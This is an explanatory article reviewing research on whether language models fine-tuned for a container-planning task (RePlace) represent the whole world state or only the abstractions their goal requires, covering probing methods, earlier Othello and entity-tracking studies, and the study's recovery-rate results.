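# Do fine-tuned language models represent the whole world or only what the goal requires? The state-abstraction probing study and its implications

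## Why did earlier studies disagree about whether language models represent the world?

A language model is a neural network that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. Researchers have argued for years over whether predicting well requires an internal representation of the situation the text describes, such as who is in the room and what is in the chest, or only "surface statistics", a very long list of correlations between words. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tested this in small artificial worlds and got conflicting results. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, proposed an explanation for the conflict and tested it on a planning task in which a model moves objects between containers. They trained models for the task and could recover from them mostly the facts that the next actions require, such as which object to handle next, and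 little of the full layout of objects.

### From text to hidden states

The models in all these studies are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. A 200-token text in a 40-layer model therefore produces 8,000 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long.

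Inside each layer, an operation called attention carries information from one token to another. When the model processes "it" in a story about a key, attention can bring in information from the hidden state of "key" thirty words earlier. In most current language models, attention can't use later tokens, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last token to compute a score for every possible next token. It then adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the computation.

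As Kim and Schuster (2023) point out in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, attention can reach any earlier token within the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once. So a model doesn't need to carry a complete description of the scene forward in its latest hidden state. If the text opened with a list of what is in ten boxes, the model can still attend to that list. A fact missing from the latest hidden state may be in an earlier one.

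A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) until it predicts a very large body of text well. Two common methods then adapt it to a particular task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example inputs paired with correct outputs, which changes the weights. In-context learning puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the question, without changing the weights.

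### Reading facts from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a model's hidden states. For example, a researcher might use a thousand short stories in which a key ends up in either a red box or a blue one. She runs each story through the model, saves the hidden state of the last token at layer 20, and labels it "red" or "blue". She then trains the probe on 800 of these labeled states, leaving the language model unchanged, and tests it on the other 200. If the probe is right 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, the hidden states carry information about where the key is.

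This method is popular, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews several problems with it. One is that a powerful probe can infer a fact that the model hasn't worked out. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this danger as the probe "learning the task". The hidden states might contain little more than a compressed copy of the story's words, from which a big enough classifier could infer the key's location. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, and they compare the score with that of a probe on a network with random weights. Another problem is that a fact can be present in the hidden states without affecting what the model does next. To check for this, researchers edit the hidden states so that the probe's output changes to a different fact, and see whether the model's output changes to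 match.

The term "world model" adds to the confusion because authors use it in two senses. A world state is a complete description of a situation at one moment, including every object, its location, and the agent's location. Some authors say "world model" when they mean that a network's hidden states encode the current world state. In the stricter sense, used from here on, a world model is knowledge from which the next world state can be predicted, given the current state and an action. For example, a list of what each box holds encodes a state, but working out how the list changes when somebody moves the key takes a world model. A probe that recovers the list is evidence that the network encodes the state, but it doesn't test whether the network can predict the next one. Li, Cao and Cheung require both, defining a world model as something that estimates facts about the state that the input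 may not show directly and keeps what is needed to predict future states. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell notes that the notion has no rigorous definition and suggests asking which questions a supposed world model can be used to answer and how easily.

### Beakers and boxes

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) reported the first positive result on text in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They fine-tuned two pre-trained transformers, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. In Alchemy, a passage lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld is a text game in which a player takes actions such as opening chests and picking up keys. The models only learned to continue the text, for example with the next instruction. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a linear probe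 to judge statements such as "the second beaker has 2 red" from the hidden states at the words that name the object. Because BART and T5 process their input in both directions, the hidden states at a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to it later.

The table gives the share of objects, and of whole world states, for which the probe got every statement right.

| | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole states |
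|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on a transformer with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Always answer with the initial state | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Always answer with the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The probe's accuracy looks much higher when scored per beaker than per whole state. If errors were independent across the seven beakers, 75.5% accuracy per beaker would mean getting about 14% of whole states right, which is roughly what the probe on T5 achieved. The researchers also wrote two texts, each ending with a different beaker empty, and transplanted the hidden states for one beaker from the second text into the first. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions the model then wrote made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and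 29.1% for the two texts without the transplant.

Kim and Schuster obtained the Alchemy outputs and broke down the probe's 75% accuracy by type of case. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so in 62.7% of the test cases the beaker was still as the text had first described it. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid ended up empty, which can be inferred from a phrase like "drain the fourth beaker" without any tracking. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these easy cases, which made up 87.6% of the total, but only 3.1% of the time on the remaining 12.4%. This seriously weakens the case that the model tracks the beakers' contents. The transplant experiment does little to strengthen it, since the beakers involved had also just been drained.

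Kim and Schuster built a task with fewer shortcuts. A text describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, then lists up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Kim and Schuster didn't use probes. They scored the text that the models wrote, and they separated boxes whose contents had changed from boxes where copying the opening description would give the right answer.

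With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and two sizes of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. Only text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, consistently beat a strong random baseline, and it was still right about more than a quarter of the boxes after seven operations had affected them. A follow-up comparison suggested that the difference came from code in the pre-training data, since every GPT-3.5 model tested had it and did better than the GPT-3 models without it. After fine-tuning, the base version of T5, a far smaller model, was nearly perfect on new scenarios of the same format. When trained on at most two operations, it was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences. It did much worse when the wording of the test differed from the training examples.

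The literature often cites this study as the negative result, which is a little unfair, because it found weak tracking in some pre-trained models but good tracking in a fine-tuned one. Later work has been more positive. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) ran the boxes task on open models such as Llama 2 and DeepSeek and supported the finding about code. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes performance on the boxes as real but still limited. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) replaced the numbered boxes with natural stories, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well, so some of the earlier weakness evidently came from the test.

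### A board game and a blindfold

The result that did most to popularise the idea of world models in transformers came from a model trained on board-game moves, not natural language. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between the player's own, which flips them to the player's colour. The input was only the sequence of squares played, drawn from 60 possible tokens, without the board or the rules. It therefore did not include the colour of the disc on a given square, which depends on the moves played so far.

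After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games in general.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at best, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. Mitchell was unimpressed at first, because a nonlinear probe might be reconstructing the board from a compressed record of the moves. The comparison with the random network is some evidence against that, and the intervention experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers edited the hidden states until the probe's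 output changed for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the hidden states were left alone. The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

A follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues changed Mitchell's mind. They relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the player's point of view. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes also work with these labels, and their accuracy exceeds 99% from the fourth layer onwards. The model represents the board state and uses it. This doesn't settle whether it has a world model in the strict sense, because the probes read only the current board.

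*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment on "blindfolded" navigation. A small transformer receives the initial layout of a grid with eight objects, an instruction such as "go to the grey key", and the actions so far, but never the current layout when tested. A probe recovered the agent's current position with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 7.4% from assuming that the agent had not moved. For the types of object across the whole board, the probe had a mean average precision of 64.4 out of 100, below the 82.2 from repeating the initial layout. In the nine squares around the agent, the probe scored 75.2 and repetition scored 39.8. Although the paper drew an optimistic conclusion, the hidden states contained much information about what the next step depends on and little about the rest of the board,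 most of which had not changed since the start anyway.

### How much of the world a task requires

Li, Cao and Cheung argue that results like these conflict because tasks differ in how much information about the world they require, and the earlier studies had not systematically controlled for this. They illustrate the point with objects in boxes. Suppose Box A holds a key and a book, Box B holds an apple, and Box C is empty. A model could record where each object is, which is enough to answer nearly any question about the scene, including what the boxes will hold after someone moves something. It could also record only how many objects each box holds (2, 1 and 0), which is enough for counting. But if it is then told "Move the key to Box C", it can work out from the counts only that Box C now has one object and that either A or B has one fewer, because the counts don't include the fact that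 the key was in Box A.

The counts are a state abstraction, a rule that treats world states as the same when they differ only in details that do not matter for some purpose. Fine-tuning a model on all kinds of questions about the boxes rewards hidden states that hold the locations, but fine-tuning only on counting does not, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to represent locations in that case.

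If a researcher trains a probe only for the full state, it will fail on the counting model, and she would conclude that the model does not represent the scene, even though a probe for the counts might have been close to perfect. Readers could make the same mistake with the whole-board scores of Yun and colleagues. The opposite mistake is possible when the task needs the full state. In Othello, one can infer most of the board from the set of legal moves, so a model that kept only what it needs to predict legal moves would also pass a full-state probe, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it has a general representation of the world.

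This explains the board and the grid well, but it is less convincing for the boxes of Kim and Schuster. Li, Cao and Cheung class the contents of the boxes as facts the task doesn't require, yet the task was to state the contents of a box. There, the easy cases in the beaker data, the lack of code in pre-training, and the fact that one study examined hidden states while the other examined answers seem to explain more of the disagreement. Still, a probe can't distinguish a model that represents the whole world from one that represents only what its goal requires unless the task makes those two things different.

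## How did the study separate the whole world from what the goal requires?

Li, Cao and Cheung needed an exact definition of what a goal requires before they could test whether a model represents only that or the whole world. They took one from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. They then built a planning task simple enough that they could work out which facts a given goal depends on in any situation.

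### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task with a set of world states, a set of actions and two functions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy π* collects the most reward in the long run.

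Many algorithms find a good policy by estimating Q*(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. This is the immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In each state, the optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q*. An agent with access to Q* can therefore evaluate every action without necessarily being able to predict how any of them would change the world.

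### Three abstractions, from finest to coarsest

Formally, a state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each world state to an abstract state, and it merges two states s₁ and s₂ when φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). Abel's thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of someone walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. Only their distance from the exit matters, so an abstraction can merge positions that differ only in how far left or right they are.

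Types of abstraction differ in what two states must have in common before φ may merge them. Li, Cao and Cheung use three.

A **dynamics-preserving abstraction** may merge s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every abstract state x,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summing over all s′ with φ(s′) = x.

φ can merge two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability. The exact next states can differ, as long as φ merges those too. One can therefore predict later abstract states from the current one, so this type of abstraction keeps the information needed for a world model. The study's name for it is "world-irrelevant", and the older name is "model-irrelevant". Both names are confusing, because the abstraction keeps the model of the world and drops only what is irrelevant to it.

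A **value-preserving abstraction** ("Q\*-irrelevant") may merge states s₁ and s₂ only if Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a. It preserves the value of every action, including bad ones, but not which state the action leads to.

A **policy-preserving abstraction** ("π\*-irrelevant") may merge states s₁ and s₂ whenever the optimal policy chooses the same action in both, π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂), so it keeps only the information needed to choose the next action. Li, Cao and Cheung call this abstraction and the value-preserving one "goal-oriented".

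If two states behave identically, their actions have the same values, and if the values are the same, so is the best action. Every dynamics-preserving abstraction is therefore also value-preserving, and every value-preserving one is also policy-preserving. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman proved this in 2006 as part of an ordering of five types of abstraction. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample to one link in their ordering, which concerns the values of actions under any policy. That link fails because a policy may act differently in two states that the abstraction merges. The three types used here depend only on optimal behaviour, so the counterexample doesn't affect them.

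The three conditions limit what an abstraction may merge but don't require it to merge anything, so a complete description of the world satisfies all of them. If a probe recovers the best next action from a model's hidden states, the model might therefore still represent everything else as well. Evidence that it keeps only what the goal requires has to come from probes that fail to recover the other facts.

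### Enough to act on, but not enough to learn from

An agent that already has a policy needs only the best action in each state, but an agent still working out its policy needs more. Walsh, Li and Littman (2006), in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report that planning and Q-learning (which estimates values from experience) both find a policy that is optimal in the full task when they run on states merged by a dynamics-preserving or value-preserving abstraction. With a policy-preserving abstraction, both can end up with a suboptimal policy.

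*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) shows why with a toy problem that reduces to two choices. At the first choice, action A gives no reward and leads to a good state, while action B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a bad state. In the good state, both actions give 3. In the bad state, A gives 0 and B gives 1. The best plan is to start with A, for a total reward of 3.

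B is a best action in both the good state and the bad state, so a policy-preserving abstraction may merge them. An agent that can't tell them apart then treats A and B as leading to the same state. Because B gives 1 more immediate reward, the agent learns to start with B and gets a total reward of 2. A value-preserving abstraction would have kept the two states separate, because B is worth 3 in the good state and 1 in the bad state.

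The values only need to be close. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) proved in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that if an abstraction merges states whose values differ by at most ε, planning with it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² of the achievable reward, for rewards between 0 and 1.

Unlike these agents, a language model fine-tuned on correct plans can copy a policy without discovering one. It might need only policy-preserving information to write the next action, and Li, Cao and Cheung expected to find at least that much in any model that does the task well. Finding value-preserving information too would mean that the model tracks more than its next move, though not necessarily where everything is.

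### Moving objects between containers

In the study's task, RePlace, a prompt describes some containers, the objects in them, the agent's location and a target arrangement, and the model has to write the actions that produce the target. The agent can only move one step, grab an object from the container it is at, or put down an object it holds. It can hold several objects at once, and it can't walk off the edge.

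An action gets a reward of r if it brings all the objects into the target arrangement. Any other legal action gets −r, and an illegal one gets −(r + r′), where r and r′ are any positive numbers. These rewards are used only to define Q*, and the models don't learn from them. In this task, Q* amounts to a count of the actions still needed, with penalties for breaking the rules.

Li, Cao and Cheung generated two datasets. In one of them, Gripper, the containers stand in a row and the agent moves left or right. A quarter of the examples are in the basic format. Another quarter use rare nouns, varied wording and descriptions such as "a small green petroleum". Another group leaves out what the agent should be holding at the end, so the model has to infer it from the objects missing from the target. The rest also list actions the agent has already taken, so the model has to work out the current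 situation. There are 50,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

Cook, which is the same size, has food ingredients in a 2×3 grid of rooms, and the agent moves north, south, east or west. Li, Cao and Cheung generated it with TextWorld, the text game used in the earlier probing work. TextWorld normally displays the state of the world after each action, which would make tracking it trivial, so they removed that feedback.

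### A worked example

In the paper's main example, from Gripper, the agent started at Basket B and has moved one step left to Basket A.

| | Bucket A | Basket A (agent here) | Basket B | Crate A | Basket C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | car, key | creature, letter | beer | coat | crown |
| Target | car | creature | empty | beer, coat | crown |

The target doesn't mention the key or the letter, which under the task instructions means the agent should be holding them at the end. Comparing the two rows gives the plan. The agent must take the letter from the container at its own position and the key from the container one step to the left. It must also move the beer from the container one step to the right to the container two steps to the right. The car, the creature, the coat and the crown stay where they are.

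So the next object is the letter, and the subgoals, meaning the containers the agent has to visit in order, are 0, −1, +1 and +2, counted from where it stands now. The full plan is to grab the letter, move left, grab the key, move right twice, grab the beer, move right and put the beer down. That makes eight actions, which is oddly long given that the paper describes Gripper's problems as needing two to six. Seven of them cost r and the last one earns r, so the value of grabbing the letter now is −6r. (The formula in the paper's appendix charges for the last action as well and gives −7r, but the discrepancy is the same for every unfinished plan.)

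Two small changes to the example show how the abstractions come apart.

First, suppose the crown is in Bucket A instead of Basket C, both now and in the target. A dynamics-preserving abstraction has to treat this as a different world state, because the agent could pick up the crown at Bucket A but not at Basket C. Both goal-oriented abstractions can merge the two situations, because the plan and the value of every action available now are the same. This wouldn't work if the crown had moved to Basket A, where the agent is, because grabbing it would become legal and the value of that action would change.

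If the crown stays where it was but the beer has to go to Basket C instead of Crate A, the last subgoal becomes +3 and the plan takes nine actions, so the value of grabbing the letter falls to −7r. A value-preserving abstraction has to separate the two situations, but a policy-preserving one can still merge them because the agent should grab the letter either way.

### Which facts belong to which abstraction

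Li, Cao and Cheung turned each abstraction into a list of predicates, the kinds of fact they then probed for. The table gives the predicates' values in the example and marks which lists include each one.

| Predicate (name in the paper) | Value in the example | World state | Dynamics-preserving | Value-preserving | Policy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container names (boxName) | Bucket A, Basket A, Basket B, Crate A, Basket C | ✓ | | | |
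| Current contents of each container (store) | first row of the table above | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Target contents of each container (store) | second row of the table above | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Objects to hold at the end (held) | key, letter | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Agent's location (agentLoc) | second container | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Objects held now (held) | none | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Objects in the agent's container (nearby) | creature, letter | | | ✓ | |
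| Subgoals (subgoal) | 0, −1, +1, +2 | | | ✓ | |
| Next object (nextObj) | letter | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Where the next object is (nextObjDirect) | in the agent's container | | | | ✓ |

The dynamics-preserving list drops only the containers' names, because no action changes them or depends on them. It doesn't need a separate entry for the objects in the agent's container, since they follow from the agent's location and the contents of all the containers. The value-preserving list includes the agent's location, the objects it holds and the objects within reach, because they determine which actions are legal. The subgoals determine how many actions remain. The policy-preserving list needs only to record whether the next object is in the agent's container and whether the agent is already holding it. The agent grabs the object in the first case, puts it down in the second, and otherwise moves towards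 it.

The value-preserving list is only approximately right. The paper's proof assumes that every legal action other than the planned one is worse by exactly r. In the example, however, the agent could fetch the key first and pick up the letter on the way back, which also takes eight actions. Grabbing the creature would waste two actions, because the agent would have to put it back. The list usually contains enough information to distinguish such cases, but if two objects in the agent's container must be moved, it includes only the one to take next. This doesn't affect the comparison much, since even a corrected list would leave out the objects in other containers that stay where they are.

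In Othello, the corresponding lists would have held nearly the same information. In RePlace, many arrangements of objects share the same next action, and a model could plan well even if the hidden state used to generate that action did not contain the crown's location.

### The models and their training

Li, Cao and Cheung tested the developers' instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They tested each model both with in-context learning, using two solved examples, and after supervised fine-tuning on correct action sequences.

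Li, Cao and Cheung kept the fine-tuning light because they wanted to teach the task while changing the models' way of representing text no more than necessary. They used LoRA adapters, which add small trainable matrices to the network and leave the original weights unchanged. They trained for one epoch on 10,000 of the 50,000 examples.

Because these models almost never solved the task without fine-tuning, the researchers added Phi-3-medium, a more capable Microsoft model that the paper labels "Phi3-17b". They also included a smaller Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters and Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million. As a baseline, they trained a six-layer transformer of Pythia-70m's size from scratch, using only RePlace. Comparing this baseline with the fine-tuned models gives some idea of what pre-training contributes.

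### From hidden states to recovery rates

For each problem, the researchers gave the model the prompt and the actions taken so far, and saved the hidden state of the last token. That state may lack facts that the model could still retrieve from earlier in the prompt through attention. They tried the last, sixth-from-last and twelfth-from-last layers, and chose the sixth from last because the probes did best there on the validation data.

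The probes were two-layer neural networks, as in the Othello study, not linear probes. The possible answers for the agent's location, the subgoals and the direction of the next object are the same in every problem, so the probe takes only the hidden state as input and picks one of those answers.

Objects are harder to probe for because one problem has a crown and a letter and the next has a boat and a map, so no fixed list of answers would cover them. The probe therefore takes the hidden state together with an embedding of a particular object, which is a vector that identifies it. To recover the contents of the third container, for example, a probe predicts whether each object in the problem is in that container. To recover the next object, the probe scores all the candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Container names work the same way, with an embedding of each name.

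The embedding can be either the model's input vectors for the words in the object's name or the average of the hidden states wherever the prompt mentions the object. The input vectors carry no information about the particular problem, but the hidden states may already contain the answer, since the model computed them while processing the text that gives the object's location. Li, Cao and Cheung therefore also ran each probe on the embedding alone, and for each predicate they kept the type of embedding for which adding the last token's hidden state helped most. They kept the hidden states at the mentions for the objects in the agent's container, and the input vectors for everything else that needed an embedding.

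The researchers used exact match to score the contents of containers, the objects held and the objects within reach. If a container holds a car and a key, and the probe finds only the car, it gets no credit. For the other predicates they used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

Some facts are easier to guess than others, so they rescaled every score into a recovery rate:

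recovery rate = max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100

Here x is the probe's score and β is the score from guessing at random in proportion to how often each answer occurs. If the agent is equally likely to be at any of five containers, guessing scores 0.2, and a probe that scores 0.9 has a recovery rate of (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.8 × 100 = 87.5. A score of 0.6 would give a recovery rate of 50, but only 20 on a yes-or-no question where guessing scores 0.5. A probe that does worse than guessing has a recovery rate of 0.

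## What did the probes recover, and how far do the numbers reach?

With two solved examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 3.07% of the Gripper problems and Mistral solved 2.12%. After supervised fine-tuning, they solved 88.30% and 92.15%, mostly in the fewest possible actions. Phi-3-medium did best without fine-tuning, solving 18.78%. Li, Cao and Cheung measured planning ability before probing because they could learn little about what planning requires from a failed probe on a model that can't plan.

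The table gives recovery rates on Gripper (0 for random guessing, 100 for a perfect probe) for two of the models, before and after fine-tuning.

| Predicate | Llama 2 13B, before | Llama 2 13B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | 21.1 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Current contents of each container | 3.5 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Target contents of each container | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
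| Objects to hold at the end | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Agent's location | 16.8 | 97.5 | 20.4 | 98.8 |
| Objects held now | 32.0 | 29.2 | 29.7 | 30.5 |
| Objects in the agent's container | 44.0 | 90.9 | 43.7 | 94.2 |
| Subgoals | 0.0 | 58.7 | 3.4 | 57.9 |
| Next object | 11.6 | 79.6 | 35.6 | 84.0 |
| Where the next object is | 17.5 | 91.7 | 17.9 | 91.7 |

After fine-tuning, the probes could recover where the agent is, what is within its reach and what it should handle next, but they could hardly recover the layout of objects. The results on Cook were very similar. For the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, the recovery rates were 99.1 for the agent's location, 74.5 for the next object and 10.1 for the current contents of the containers.

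The probes had two layers, so they might have computed some answers themselves. Single-layer probes scored lower on two predicates for Llama 2 13B (80.9 for the objects in the agent's container and 55 for the subgoals), but the other scores changed by less than a point. The main results are averages over three runs that differed very little.

Li, Cao and Cheung write that the models mostly "discard" the layout, which is a strong word for the last token, because the probes hardly found the layout there before fine-tuning either. The clearest loss is in Phi-3-medium, where the rate for container names fell from 39.6 to 23.3. Even the rate of about 18 that remains for container names in the other models may overstate what the hidden states contain. In the paper's examples, Basket B is always somewhere to the right of Basket A, so a probe can beat random guessing from the name alone.

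The paper also concludes that better pre-training has a similar effect to fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is thinner. It rests largely on Phi-3-medium, which without fine-tuning had rates of 75.7 for the agent's location and 36.9 for the next object. But untuned Mistral had rates of 59.0 and 32.5 for the same two measures and solved almost none of the problems, while untuned Llama 3 solved 10.36% of them with a rate of only 20.4 for the agent's location.

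### Changing what the goal requires

If the goal determines what a model represents, changing the goal should change what the probes recover. Li, Cao and Cheung tested this with colour, which is irrelevant to the original Gripper task. In their new version, the target arrangement also specifies the objects' colours, and the agent can paint an object within reach a different colour (red, blue, green or yellow). They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 13B on the original task and another on the new one.

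They then probed for each object's colour and for whether an object within reach is *not* a given colour, which determines whether the agent may paint it that colour. The recovery rate for colour was 0 in the model trained on the original task and 1.92 in the model trained to paint. For the second fact, the rates were 0 and 37.70.

This is the paper's best evidence that the training goal matters, since the two models started out identical. It is less clear evidence of what kind of colour information the painting model keeps. The recovered fact concerns only objects within reach, while the colour probe covered every object, so a nearby object's colour might have been recoverable too. The score of 37.70 is also modest compared with about 80 for the next object.

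In the other experiment, Li, Cao and Cheung fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on plans with random legal moves that don't lead to the goal, to see whether more exploration would produce a more general representation. The table compares the average recovery rates for each abstraction.

| Training data | World state | Dynamics-preserving | Value-preserving | Policy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 28.5 | 30.6 | 73.0 | 87.8 |
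| Plans with random moves | 25.5 | 27.4 | 63.3 | 72.1 |

In the random-move experiment, goal-oriented recovery fell, as the researchers expected for a model that imitates worse plans, and general recovery didn't rise. There was no obvious reason for it to rise, because the model still only had to imitate actions, and producing a random legal move requires only the agent's location, the objects it holds and the objects within reach. A model trained to predict the next world state would be a better test of whether a different objective makes the layout recoverable. The researchers ran the colour and random-move experiments only once each.

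### The layout is still in the model

The main results come from probes on the hidden state of the last token, from which the model generates the next action. For the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, Li, Cao and Cheung also trained probes on the average of the hidden states where the prompt mentions the objects and containers, with and without the last token's state.

| Predicate | Mentions only | Mentions and last token |
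|---|---|---|
| Container names | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Current contents of each container | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Target contents of each container | 95.2 | 93.0 |
| Objects in the agent's container | 42.5 | 92.1 |

So the model represents where the objects are, but it doesn't copy the whole layout into the hidden state from which it writes its next action. Li, Cao and Cheung specify that the general information is suppressed "during decoding", meaning while the model generates its answer. They suggest that the model combines the locations stored at the mentions with the agent's location to work out what is within reach. This seems plausible and fits the last row well. The fine-tuned model still has the layout, despite the word "discard".

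The model also doesn't need to copy it, because attention can retrieve a location when the plan requires it. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested a simpler kind of retrieval by giving models a list of names, each paired with a one-word task, and asking for one name's task. For the 12 more recent models, recall fell more than halfway to chance at a median of 16 pairs, whereas the worked example from Gripper has only seven objects.

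It's harder to say whether the mentions contain the current layout or only the one the prompt first described, because a hidden state can't reflect later text. In RePlace, the prompt gives the initial arrangement, then the target, then any actions already taken, so the word "key" in the initial arrangement can't reflect the agent picking up the key. A repeated mention can reflect more. When Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral a passage twice in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, the second copy of an early phrase could reflect the whole first copy. The second mention of "key" in RePlace is in the target, so it can reflect the initial arrangement but not the actions.

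Only the mentions in the actions themselves could reflect a move. There is always at least one, because the agent has to grab or put down an object by name. An average over all the mentions could therefore, in principle, include information about the object's current place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that probes recovered updated contents poorly from the phrases describing each operation in the boxes task, although it tested untuned models and probed the box numbers instead of the object names.

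The score of 95.7 doesn't settle this, because a probe that always gave the initial contents would often be right. Gripper plans take only a few actions, and many objects never move. Li, Cao and Cheung don't report such a baseline. Li, Nye and Andreas did in their study of beakers, where it scored about 13 points below their probe when measured per beaker.

The score of 42.5 for the objects in the agent's container suggests that the mentions are out of date. The prompt gives the agent's starting position before it lists the objects, so a mention can reflect whether an object is within reach at the start, but not whether the agent has since walked away. Adding the last token more than doubles the score.

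### Two ways of identifying an object

The probes for the contents of all the containers used word vectors to identify objects, while those for the agent's own container used the hidden states where the objects were mentioned, which are more informative. The comparison looks unfair. If the researchers had used those hidden states for both, both scores in the main table would have been above 90.

Their defence is conditional probing, a method that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed in *Conditional probing* to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation, then subtract the first score from the second. Suppose a model's hidden states encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. A direct comparison of the two would suggest that the hidden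 states contain less information about part of speech than the word does, but conditional probing would show that they add some.

Here the baseline is the object's embedding and the representation is the last token's hidden state. With the mentions as the embedding, the last token added about 50 points for the objects in the agent's container but subtracted 2.4 points for the current contents of all the containers. Li, Cao and Cheung therefore used word vectors as the embedding for the contents, which gave the last token the best chance of adding points.

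This is a good reason for the choice, but the main results give the combined probe's full score compared with random guessing, not the difference that Hewitt and colleagues would calculate. So the 90.9 for the objects in the agent's container includes about 42 points that the mentions supply on their own, while the 7.8 for the current contents includes none. The last token therefore adds about 50 points to the first score and at most about 8 to the second, which is a smaller gap than the table suggests but still a large one.

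The same correction makes the effect of fine-tuning look clearer. Before fine-tuning, the rate for the objects in the agent's container was about 44 in all three Llama models, close to the rate from the mentions alone in the fine-tuned model, so the last token probably contributed almost nothing. Probing for those objects with word vectors too would have been a more direct check, but the paper doesn't report that score.

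### What the averages include

Li, Cao and Cheung summarise their results by averaging the recovery rates of all the predicates on each abstraction's list. But some predicates are on more than one list. The agent's location and the objects currently held are both dynamics-preserving and value-preserving, so a high score for the agent's location raises both averages. For Llama 3 8B on Gripper, removing the shared predicates changes the results considerably.

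| Predicates in the average | Dynamics-preserving, before | Dynamics-preserving, after | Value-preserving, before | Value-preserving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 73.1 |
| Without the agent's location | 13.5 | 13.6 | 28.1 | 66.6 |
| Without the agent's location or objects held now | 8.1 | 8.0 | 27.6 | 78.7 |

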